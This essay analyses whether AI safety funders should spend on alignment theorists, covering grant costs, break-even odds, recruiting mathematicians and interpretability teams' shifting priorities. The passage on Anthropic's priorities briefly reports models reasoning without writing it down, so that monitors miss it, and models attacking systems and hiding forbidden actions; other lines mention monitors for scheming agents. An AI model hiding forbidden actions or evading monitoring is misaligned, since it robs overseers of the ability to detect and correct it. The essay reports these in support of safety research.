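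The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

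A theorist who starts learning about alignment at MAISI in January 2027 might not be very useful until early 2028. Suppose training takes a year and AI overtakes human theorists at everything after 18 months. The newcomer then contributes six months of useful work, while someone who already knows the field contributes 18. If AI took ten years instead, the newcomer would contribute nine years and the experienced researcher ten. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for favouring people who need little training, as Resolution does in its hiring.

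But AI also makes good judgement more productive. Suppose each researcher can direct ten times as much work as before in the last six of those 18 months. Those six months are then worth 60 ordinary ones, so the experienced researcher contributes the equivalent of 72 months and the newcomer 60, or five sixths as much. On this view, it is worth training people now so that they are ready when the models become most useful. Resolution seems to agree in principle. It says new ideas will be especially valuable once automation works, and regrets that its own hiring may reduce opportunities for younger researchers.

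The second calculation assumes that a year is enough to learn which questions matter. Even Murfet took longer than that to produce usable methods. AI may speed up this learning by explaining the literature and quickly finding counterexamples to a beginner's ideas. It could also help a beginner produce plausible work for months without noticing a basic misunderstanding. MAISI could find out which happens by asking experienced researchers to judge its visitors' choice of problems at the start and end of the semester.

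The acceleration METR measured was mostly on tasks with clear answers. If models keep improving faster on those than on fuzzy ones, people who can handle fuzzy questions will become more valuable for a while. Nobody knows how long that will last, so a two-year grant is easier to justify than a permanent post.

### A larger pool of mathematicians

In 2022, alignment researchers debated whether to email Terence Tao. Mathematicians now have much stronger reasons to consider changing subjects, because a model may prove the conjecture they have been working on.

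Universities are also under pressure to make moving easier. At the October summit, Harvard CMSA's participants recommended flexible leave and joint appointments for mathematicians who want to work outside academia. They wanted departments to stop valuing the first proof of a result above everything else, particularly when AI can find it with little effort, and to give more credit for new questions, conjectures and clear explanations. They also suggested that, for now, departments might let job applicants leave future plans out of their research statements, although young researchers normally have to describe their next five years in detail.

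A mathematician who spends a year on alignment in 2027 will therefore probably give up less than one who did so in 2022, but more applicants won't necessarily mean more suitable ones. AI most directly threatens mathematicians whose main strength is solving problems that other people have stated, and alignment now needs that strength less. Those best at inventing definitions and asking questions have less reason to leave, and universities that follow the summit's advice will try harder to keep them. Some applicants will also care more about escaping a shrinking field than about AI safety.

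Levine's collection could help recruiters tell these groups apart. A recruiter could give each candidate 20 problems from it and a week with a good model to help with the mathematics, and ask which three are worth solving and what would change if somebody solved them. Experienced alignment researchers would read the answers, which should reveal more about a candidate's judgement than another proof would.

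## Is the money better spent on theorists than on other safety work?

A funder could instead spend a theorist's grant on experiments with current models, on training younger researchers or on campaigning for regulation. A theorist's project costs about as much as an empirical one, so the choice depends mainly on how likely developers are to use the results and how much good their use would do.

### What does a recruit cost?

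If the Alignment Project's 60 grants used up its whole £27m fund, they averaged £450,000 (about $600,000) each. They probably used less, because UK AISI still expected to hold a second round when it announced them. The average isn't the cost of one theorist, since a project may employ several people and many of the 60 aren't theoretical. It also leaves out the time AISI's Research Sponsors spent on proposals.

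MAISI's initial $10m comes to about $333,000 per visitor if it funds one semester and fills all 30 places Hemmadi describes. If the money lasts four semesters, the cost falls to about $83,000 per visitor. Neither figure includes any salary that a visitor's university keeps paying, or the time of the people who teach the visitors. At one to three hours a week for 15 weeks, each visitor would need 15 to 45 hours from an experienced alignment researcher, which would add less than $23,000 even at $500 an hour.

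Resolution looks far more expensive. Its $108m base grant works out to between $1.35m and $2.7m for each of the 40 to 80 people it plans to employ. But the money may have to last several years, so this isn't an annual cost. Resolution will also spend a good deal of it on computing.

Empirical safety work costs about as much. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the AI Safety Fund gave more than $5m to 11 grantees for applied projects such as Apollo Research's monitors for scheming agents. Maksym Andriushchenko, who finished a doctorate in machine learning in 2024, received $1m for a new safety research group in Tübingen, according to the ELLIS Institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026).

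Some options are much cheaper. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for the company's model-training service to people studying the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

| Spending | Published sum | Cost per project or person |
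|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27m, 60 projects | Up to £450,000 (about $600,000) |
| MAISI | $10m, up to 30 visitors a semester | About $333,000 if it covers one full semester |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5m, 11 grantees | About $455,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10m, 27 grants | About $370,000 |
| Andriushchenko's group | $1m | $1m for a whole group |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Individual grants | $5,000 to $200,000 |
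| Thinking Machines Lab | Individual grants | Up to $50,000 in credits |

The average Alignment Project grant would pay for 12 of Thinking Machines Lab's largest awards. Those awards don't cover salaries, though, so they mostly help people who already have a job and an idea.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a fairly cheap way to learn whether a theorist suits the work. Candidates usually spend ten weeks there as visiting researchers before either side commits to a full-time job, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a physicist who visited for two weeks. ARC gave the physicist small projects suited to a background in statistical physics, and the physicist found ARC's problems "astonishingly concrete". If a visiting researcher costs the equivalent of $300,000 a year, ten weeks costs about $58,000. If one visitor in five is a good fit, finding that person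 costs about $290,000, which is less than half the average Alignment Project grant, and the funder also learns a lot about all five visitors.

### How valuable would a theoretical result have to be?

A theoretical result makes a deployed system safer only if several things go right. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a grant has a 0.3 chance of yielding a result, the result has a 0.1 chance of applying to frontier systems, and a company has a 0.2 chance of adopting it in time. The chance that anyone uses it is then 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.006. For the grant to be a better use of money, the result would have to be worth more than about 167 times as much as an empirical result that costs the same and is certain to be useful.

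| Input | Starting value | Break-even multiple if it rises by 0.1 | Break-even multiple if it were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant yields a result | 0.3 | 125 | 50 |
| The result applies to frontier systems | 0.1 | 83 | 17 |
| A company adopts it in time | 0.2 | 111 | 33 |

Doubling any of the three probabilities halves the multiple, but applicability has the most room to improve and is the hardest to estimate. The multiple would be nearly 1,700 if applicability were 0.01 and 56 if it were 0.3.

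Hiring eminent theorists mostly improves the first input, the chance that the theorem is proved. A brilliant theorist is no more likely than a good one to have chosen a theorem that applies to real networks. Paying an experimenter to test the theorem's assumptions might do more. If this added 20 per cent to the grant and doubled the chance that the result applied, the multiple would fall from 167 to 100, including the extra cost.

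The comparison is also unfair to theory because it assumes empirical results are certain to be useful. If an empirical project has an even chance of passing each of the three steps, its chance of being useful is 0.125, and the multiple drops to about 21. If there is also an 80 per cent chance that a company would have done the same experiment anyway, the grant adds only a fifth as much, and the multiple drops to about 4. Similarly, another researcher, or now an AI model, might have proved the theorem without the grant.

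So reasonable guesses can put the break-even point anywhere from 4 to more than 1,000. The calculation can't settle whether a funder should back theory, but it shows what someone must believe to support it. It also leaves out negative results, which can be useful even if no company adopts anything.

The physicist who visited ARC gives an example of how one result could be worth much more than another by showing something that testing can't. A million clean tests can show only that disasters happen in roughly one use in a million or fewer, which isn't reassuring if billions of people will use the system for years. But if researchers understood the system well enough to show that a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, they could conclude that the chance of all three is below 10⁻³⁰, which no feasible number of tests could establish.

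Such an explanation would be extremely valuable, but almost all of the benefit depends on the three conditions being independent. If a single flaw can cause all three at once, the chance of disaster could be close to 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ times higher than if they were independent. ARC cannot yet provide an explanation like this for any realistic model.

The value of theory also depends on how hard alignment is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic uses a chart by Chris Olah that compares possible levels of difficulty to the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem. If alignment is like the steam engine, developers only need to train away bad behaviour they can detect, and Hubinger doesn't expect them to fail. But he thinks it could well be as hard as Apollo, and that researchers have little evidence to rule this out. He is somewhat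 sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

Even a very hard problem might not need theorists. Apollo, for example, was mostly engineering based on known physics. The best case for theory is a world in which engineers can't succeed without new mathematics. Suppose a theoretical result would be worth 500 guaranteed empirical results in that world and nothing in any other. Theory then breaks even if the probability of that world is one in three, using the original multiple of 167, or about 4 per cent, using the multiple of 21.

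### Do many bets improve the odds?

Resolution acknowledges that all of its research bets could fail. A funder might reasonably back several long shots anyway, because only one has to succeed. If ten independent bets each have a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

But a 5 per cent chance is much higher than the 0.6 per cent in the break-even calculation. If each project had a 0.6 per cent chance, ten projects would have only about a 6 per cent chance of producing anything that a company used, and 60, as many as the Alignment Project funded, would have about a 30 per cent chance.

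At least one success is less likely when the bets can fail for a shared reason. Suppose all ten depend on the assumption that theorems about idealised learners are informative about real neural networks, and this has a 25 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each bet independently has a 20 per cent chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each bet still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now 0.25 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 22 per cent.

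| | Ten bets | Twenty bets |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 64% |
| All relying on one doubtful assumption | 22% | 25% |

Adding ten more bets raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points when the bets are independent, but by only about 2 when they share the assumption. So a funder who already supports ten debate theorists would gain more from funding one researcher who doesn't believe in debate than from funding several more who do. Hiring from ten university departments doesn't guarantee independence, because the researchers may all make the same assumptions about how training works.

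Resolution counters that its bets can fill each other's gaps. For example, learning theorists might work out which equilibria training can reach, and debate theorists could then design protocols around those. This is its main reason for putting everyone in one organisation. Groups that exchange ideas only every six months will have very few chances to combine them if superintelligence is a few years away.

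Suppose each area has a 20 per cent chance of a partial success. If these successes are independent, the chance that two particular areas both succeed is 4 per cent, which is nearly as good as another 5 per cent bet. Ten areas make 45 pairs, so even a few that fit together would noticeably improve the odds. But people who work closely together tend to pick up each other's assumptions, which makes it more likely that they will all be wrong. Resolution's research directors are independent partly to prevent this.

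### What do empirical researchers think of theory?

Several teams that once hoped to understand neural networks completely now have more modest goals. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. But he thinks interpretability has already produced useful safety tools and can produce many more.

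Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains how Nanda's team now works. The team chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and finds a task that gives experimental feedback, such as discovering the hidden goal of a model trained to have one. It then tries the simplest methods first. The team still allows curiosity-driven research, but recommends setting a time limit and then checking the results on a real task. It wants more researchers in companies and universities to work this way, because it is easy to do research that makes no real progress.

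Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved from its long-term attempt to fully explain neural networks toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

Lindsey's reasons show what a safety budget could fund instead of theory. Developers catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore need tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Models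 have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

Neither team was mainly trying to prove theorems, so their experience is indirect evidence about theorists, but it is still discouraging. These researchers had access to leading models and wealthy employers, and they didn't get the complete understanding they wanted. A theorist who hopes for guarantees about the same networks should explain what will go differently. Resolution can answer that a guarantee about the training process might not require understanding every part of the finished network. Resolution also argues that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than experiments that only try to improve a score, though a proof doesn't show that the theorem is relevant.

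The changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic also support Resolution's complaint that urgent work draws company researchers away from other approaches. If companies now do less long-term research, an outside institute doing it is less likely to duplicate their work.

Some empirical researchers like theory more than these changes suggest. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which mostly runs experiments, wrote in a discussion on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026) that he thought ARC's work was worth trying, given what people knew beforehand. He was much harsher about mechanistic interpretability, which he thought had probably been bad for AI safety overall because the people working on it could have done something better. He also thought its ambitious mood had made the research worse. So Shlegeris objects to ambitious work that takes up many of a field's researchers and encourages careless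 claims, and a small theory group can avoid these problems more easily than a $160m institute.

Dan Braun, who started that discussion, thinks the typical safety researcher isn't ambitious enough, because jobs and funding reward safer choices. He thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious projects that failed. A portfolio of long shots needs people who are willing to spend years on something that probably won't work, so the incentives he describes are a problem for anyone who wants one.

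Yair Halberstadt makes a different case for practical work in *Why I support prosaic alignment* (2026). Prosaic alignment means adapting the methods developers use on current models. Halberstadt doesn't expect these methods to work on a superintelligence that has repeatedly improved itself, but argues that they only need to keep AI safe until it can solve the theoretical problem for us. As support, Halberstadt says that AI has already proved the Riemann hypothesis without doing much harm. Halberstadt wants theorists to concentrate on breaking alignment into mathematical questions that future models can answer, and suspects that models may become good at breaking it down too.

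This division of labour is plausible, but the Riemann hypothesis is a favourable example because computers could check the proof. Nobody has a checker for "solve alignment". Halberstadt wants people to verify the model's solution, and theorists may be needed for that even if they don't help find it.

Some theorists have become empirical researchers. Barak, whose earlier work includes the proof about erasing watermarks, is a Harvard professor who also works on alignment and safety at OpenAI. In January 2026, he explained why he was excited by "confessions", in which a model reports afterwards whether it followed its instructions. In his essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he favours practical approaches over theoretical ones. Irving and Christiano made the same move years earlier when they helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback.

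A funder who hires a theorist is therefore also paying for the chance that the theorist will switch to something more useful. The break-even calculation leaves out this chance, which could be worth a lot. But these three are unusually successful, and all had the opportunity to work with large models. A theorist without that opportunity, on a three-year grant to prove theorems, may find it much harder to switch.

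### Why do funders back theory?

The money for theory comes out of AI safety funding, which is growing rapidly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the philanthropy committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351m in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1bn in 2026, and committed $352m in August alone.

Resolution and MAISI account for $170m of that, or at most 17 per cent of the year's total. If Resolution receives only its base grant, the share is at most about 12 per cent. Resolution also runs experiments, so not all of this is for theory, but Coefficient Giving supports other theorists too. The Resolution grant is larger than the combined grants to Redwood (more than $70m over two years) and the AI-progress tracker Epoch AI ($68m over three years). Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief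 executive, called the Resolution grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026).

Coefficient Giving says it wants to give a team a lot of money from the start when it has high conviction in it. It is hurrying because powerful AI may arrive within a few years. It also expects new donors, and wants to build organisations now that can use those donors' money well. Organisations take time to hire and plan, so it thinks a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years.

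These are reasons to spend quickly, but they don't explain why so much should go to theory. Short timelines favour work that pays off soon, because they make it less likely that a company will adopt a theorem in time. Coefficient Giving may have a good answer, such as its confidence in Irving or the shortage of large theory groups. It says that it is uncertain about timelines and that most of its work would be worth doing even if timelines were long.

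It has also shortened its investigations. It approved MAISI's grant 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Approving grants this way is sensible for a $10m experiment that can be stopped after a semester, but it is riskier for theory than for most other work because a funder may not discover a mistake for years.

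UK AISI argues that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, so it wants ideas from many disciplines, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. This argument applies more directly to theory, but it is a good reason for variety rather than for theory in particular. The £27m came from a coalition with 15 partners, so it doesn't show how much of its own budget AISI was willing to spend on theorists.

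Other funders have different priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, it gave about $35m to AI safety in 2025, and Tallinn's priorities include restricting AI through measures such as datacentre certification, liability laws, speed limits and off-switches. They also include safety specifications, which a theorist could help write, so the fund may support some theory.

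Restricting AI could make theory more valuable. If limits on the pace of AI development doubled the chance that companies adopt a result in time, from 0.2 to 0.4, they would halve the break-even multiple for every theory grant. A funder who favors slow research therefore has a reason to fund some political work too, if the restrictions have a realistic chance of becoming law.

The funders in the bulletin expect to give roughly $1.8bn in 2026, though some of that is counted twice. Resolution and MAISI's $170m is about a tenth of the total. Two grants have made theory a substantial but not dominant part of the field's budget.

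### Competition for senior staff

When budgets grow this fast, money stops being the main limit. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own work is limited mainly by a shortage of staff. The main downside of hiring an experienced researcher is then that another project loses them.

Resolution admits that it may recruit people whom other new organisations need as founders. It had nearly 30 staff a couple of months after its launch, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Some of them had moved from Timaeus or UK AISI. Moving people between alignment organisations adds no one to the field, though they may achieve more together and with money for computing. Resolution's case depends on that gain being larger than the loss to the organisations they left.

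Coefficient Giving may be making the competition worse. It encourages its grantees to raise salaries to attract the best people, and it is paying Resolution, Redwood and Epoch to expand at the same time. If they all want the same 50 researchers, higher pay will mostly move those researchers between organizations. It will add researchers only if it attracts people from elsewhere, and Coefficient Giving is trying to attract them by encouraging employees of AI companies to start their own projects. Resolution's pay might also attract some of those employees.

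By contrast, a number theorist from outside the field who visits MAISI probably wouldn't otherwise have run experiments on language models, so the visit doesn't take a researcher away from empirical safety groups. Those groups do lose the time of whoever teaches the visitor. That time seems to cost little, but a grant can't simply replace it, because there is nobody with the same experience to hire.

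Resolution acknowledges that junior researchers may suffer most, and is interested in creating posts like university postdoctoral fellowships for those with their own research agendas. If it spent 5 per cent of its base grant, or $5.4m, on such posts elsewhere, it could employ nine people for two years at $300,000 each a year, but they would still need somebody to supervise them.
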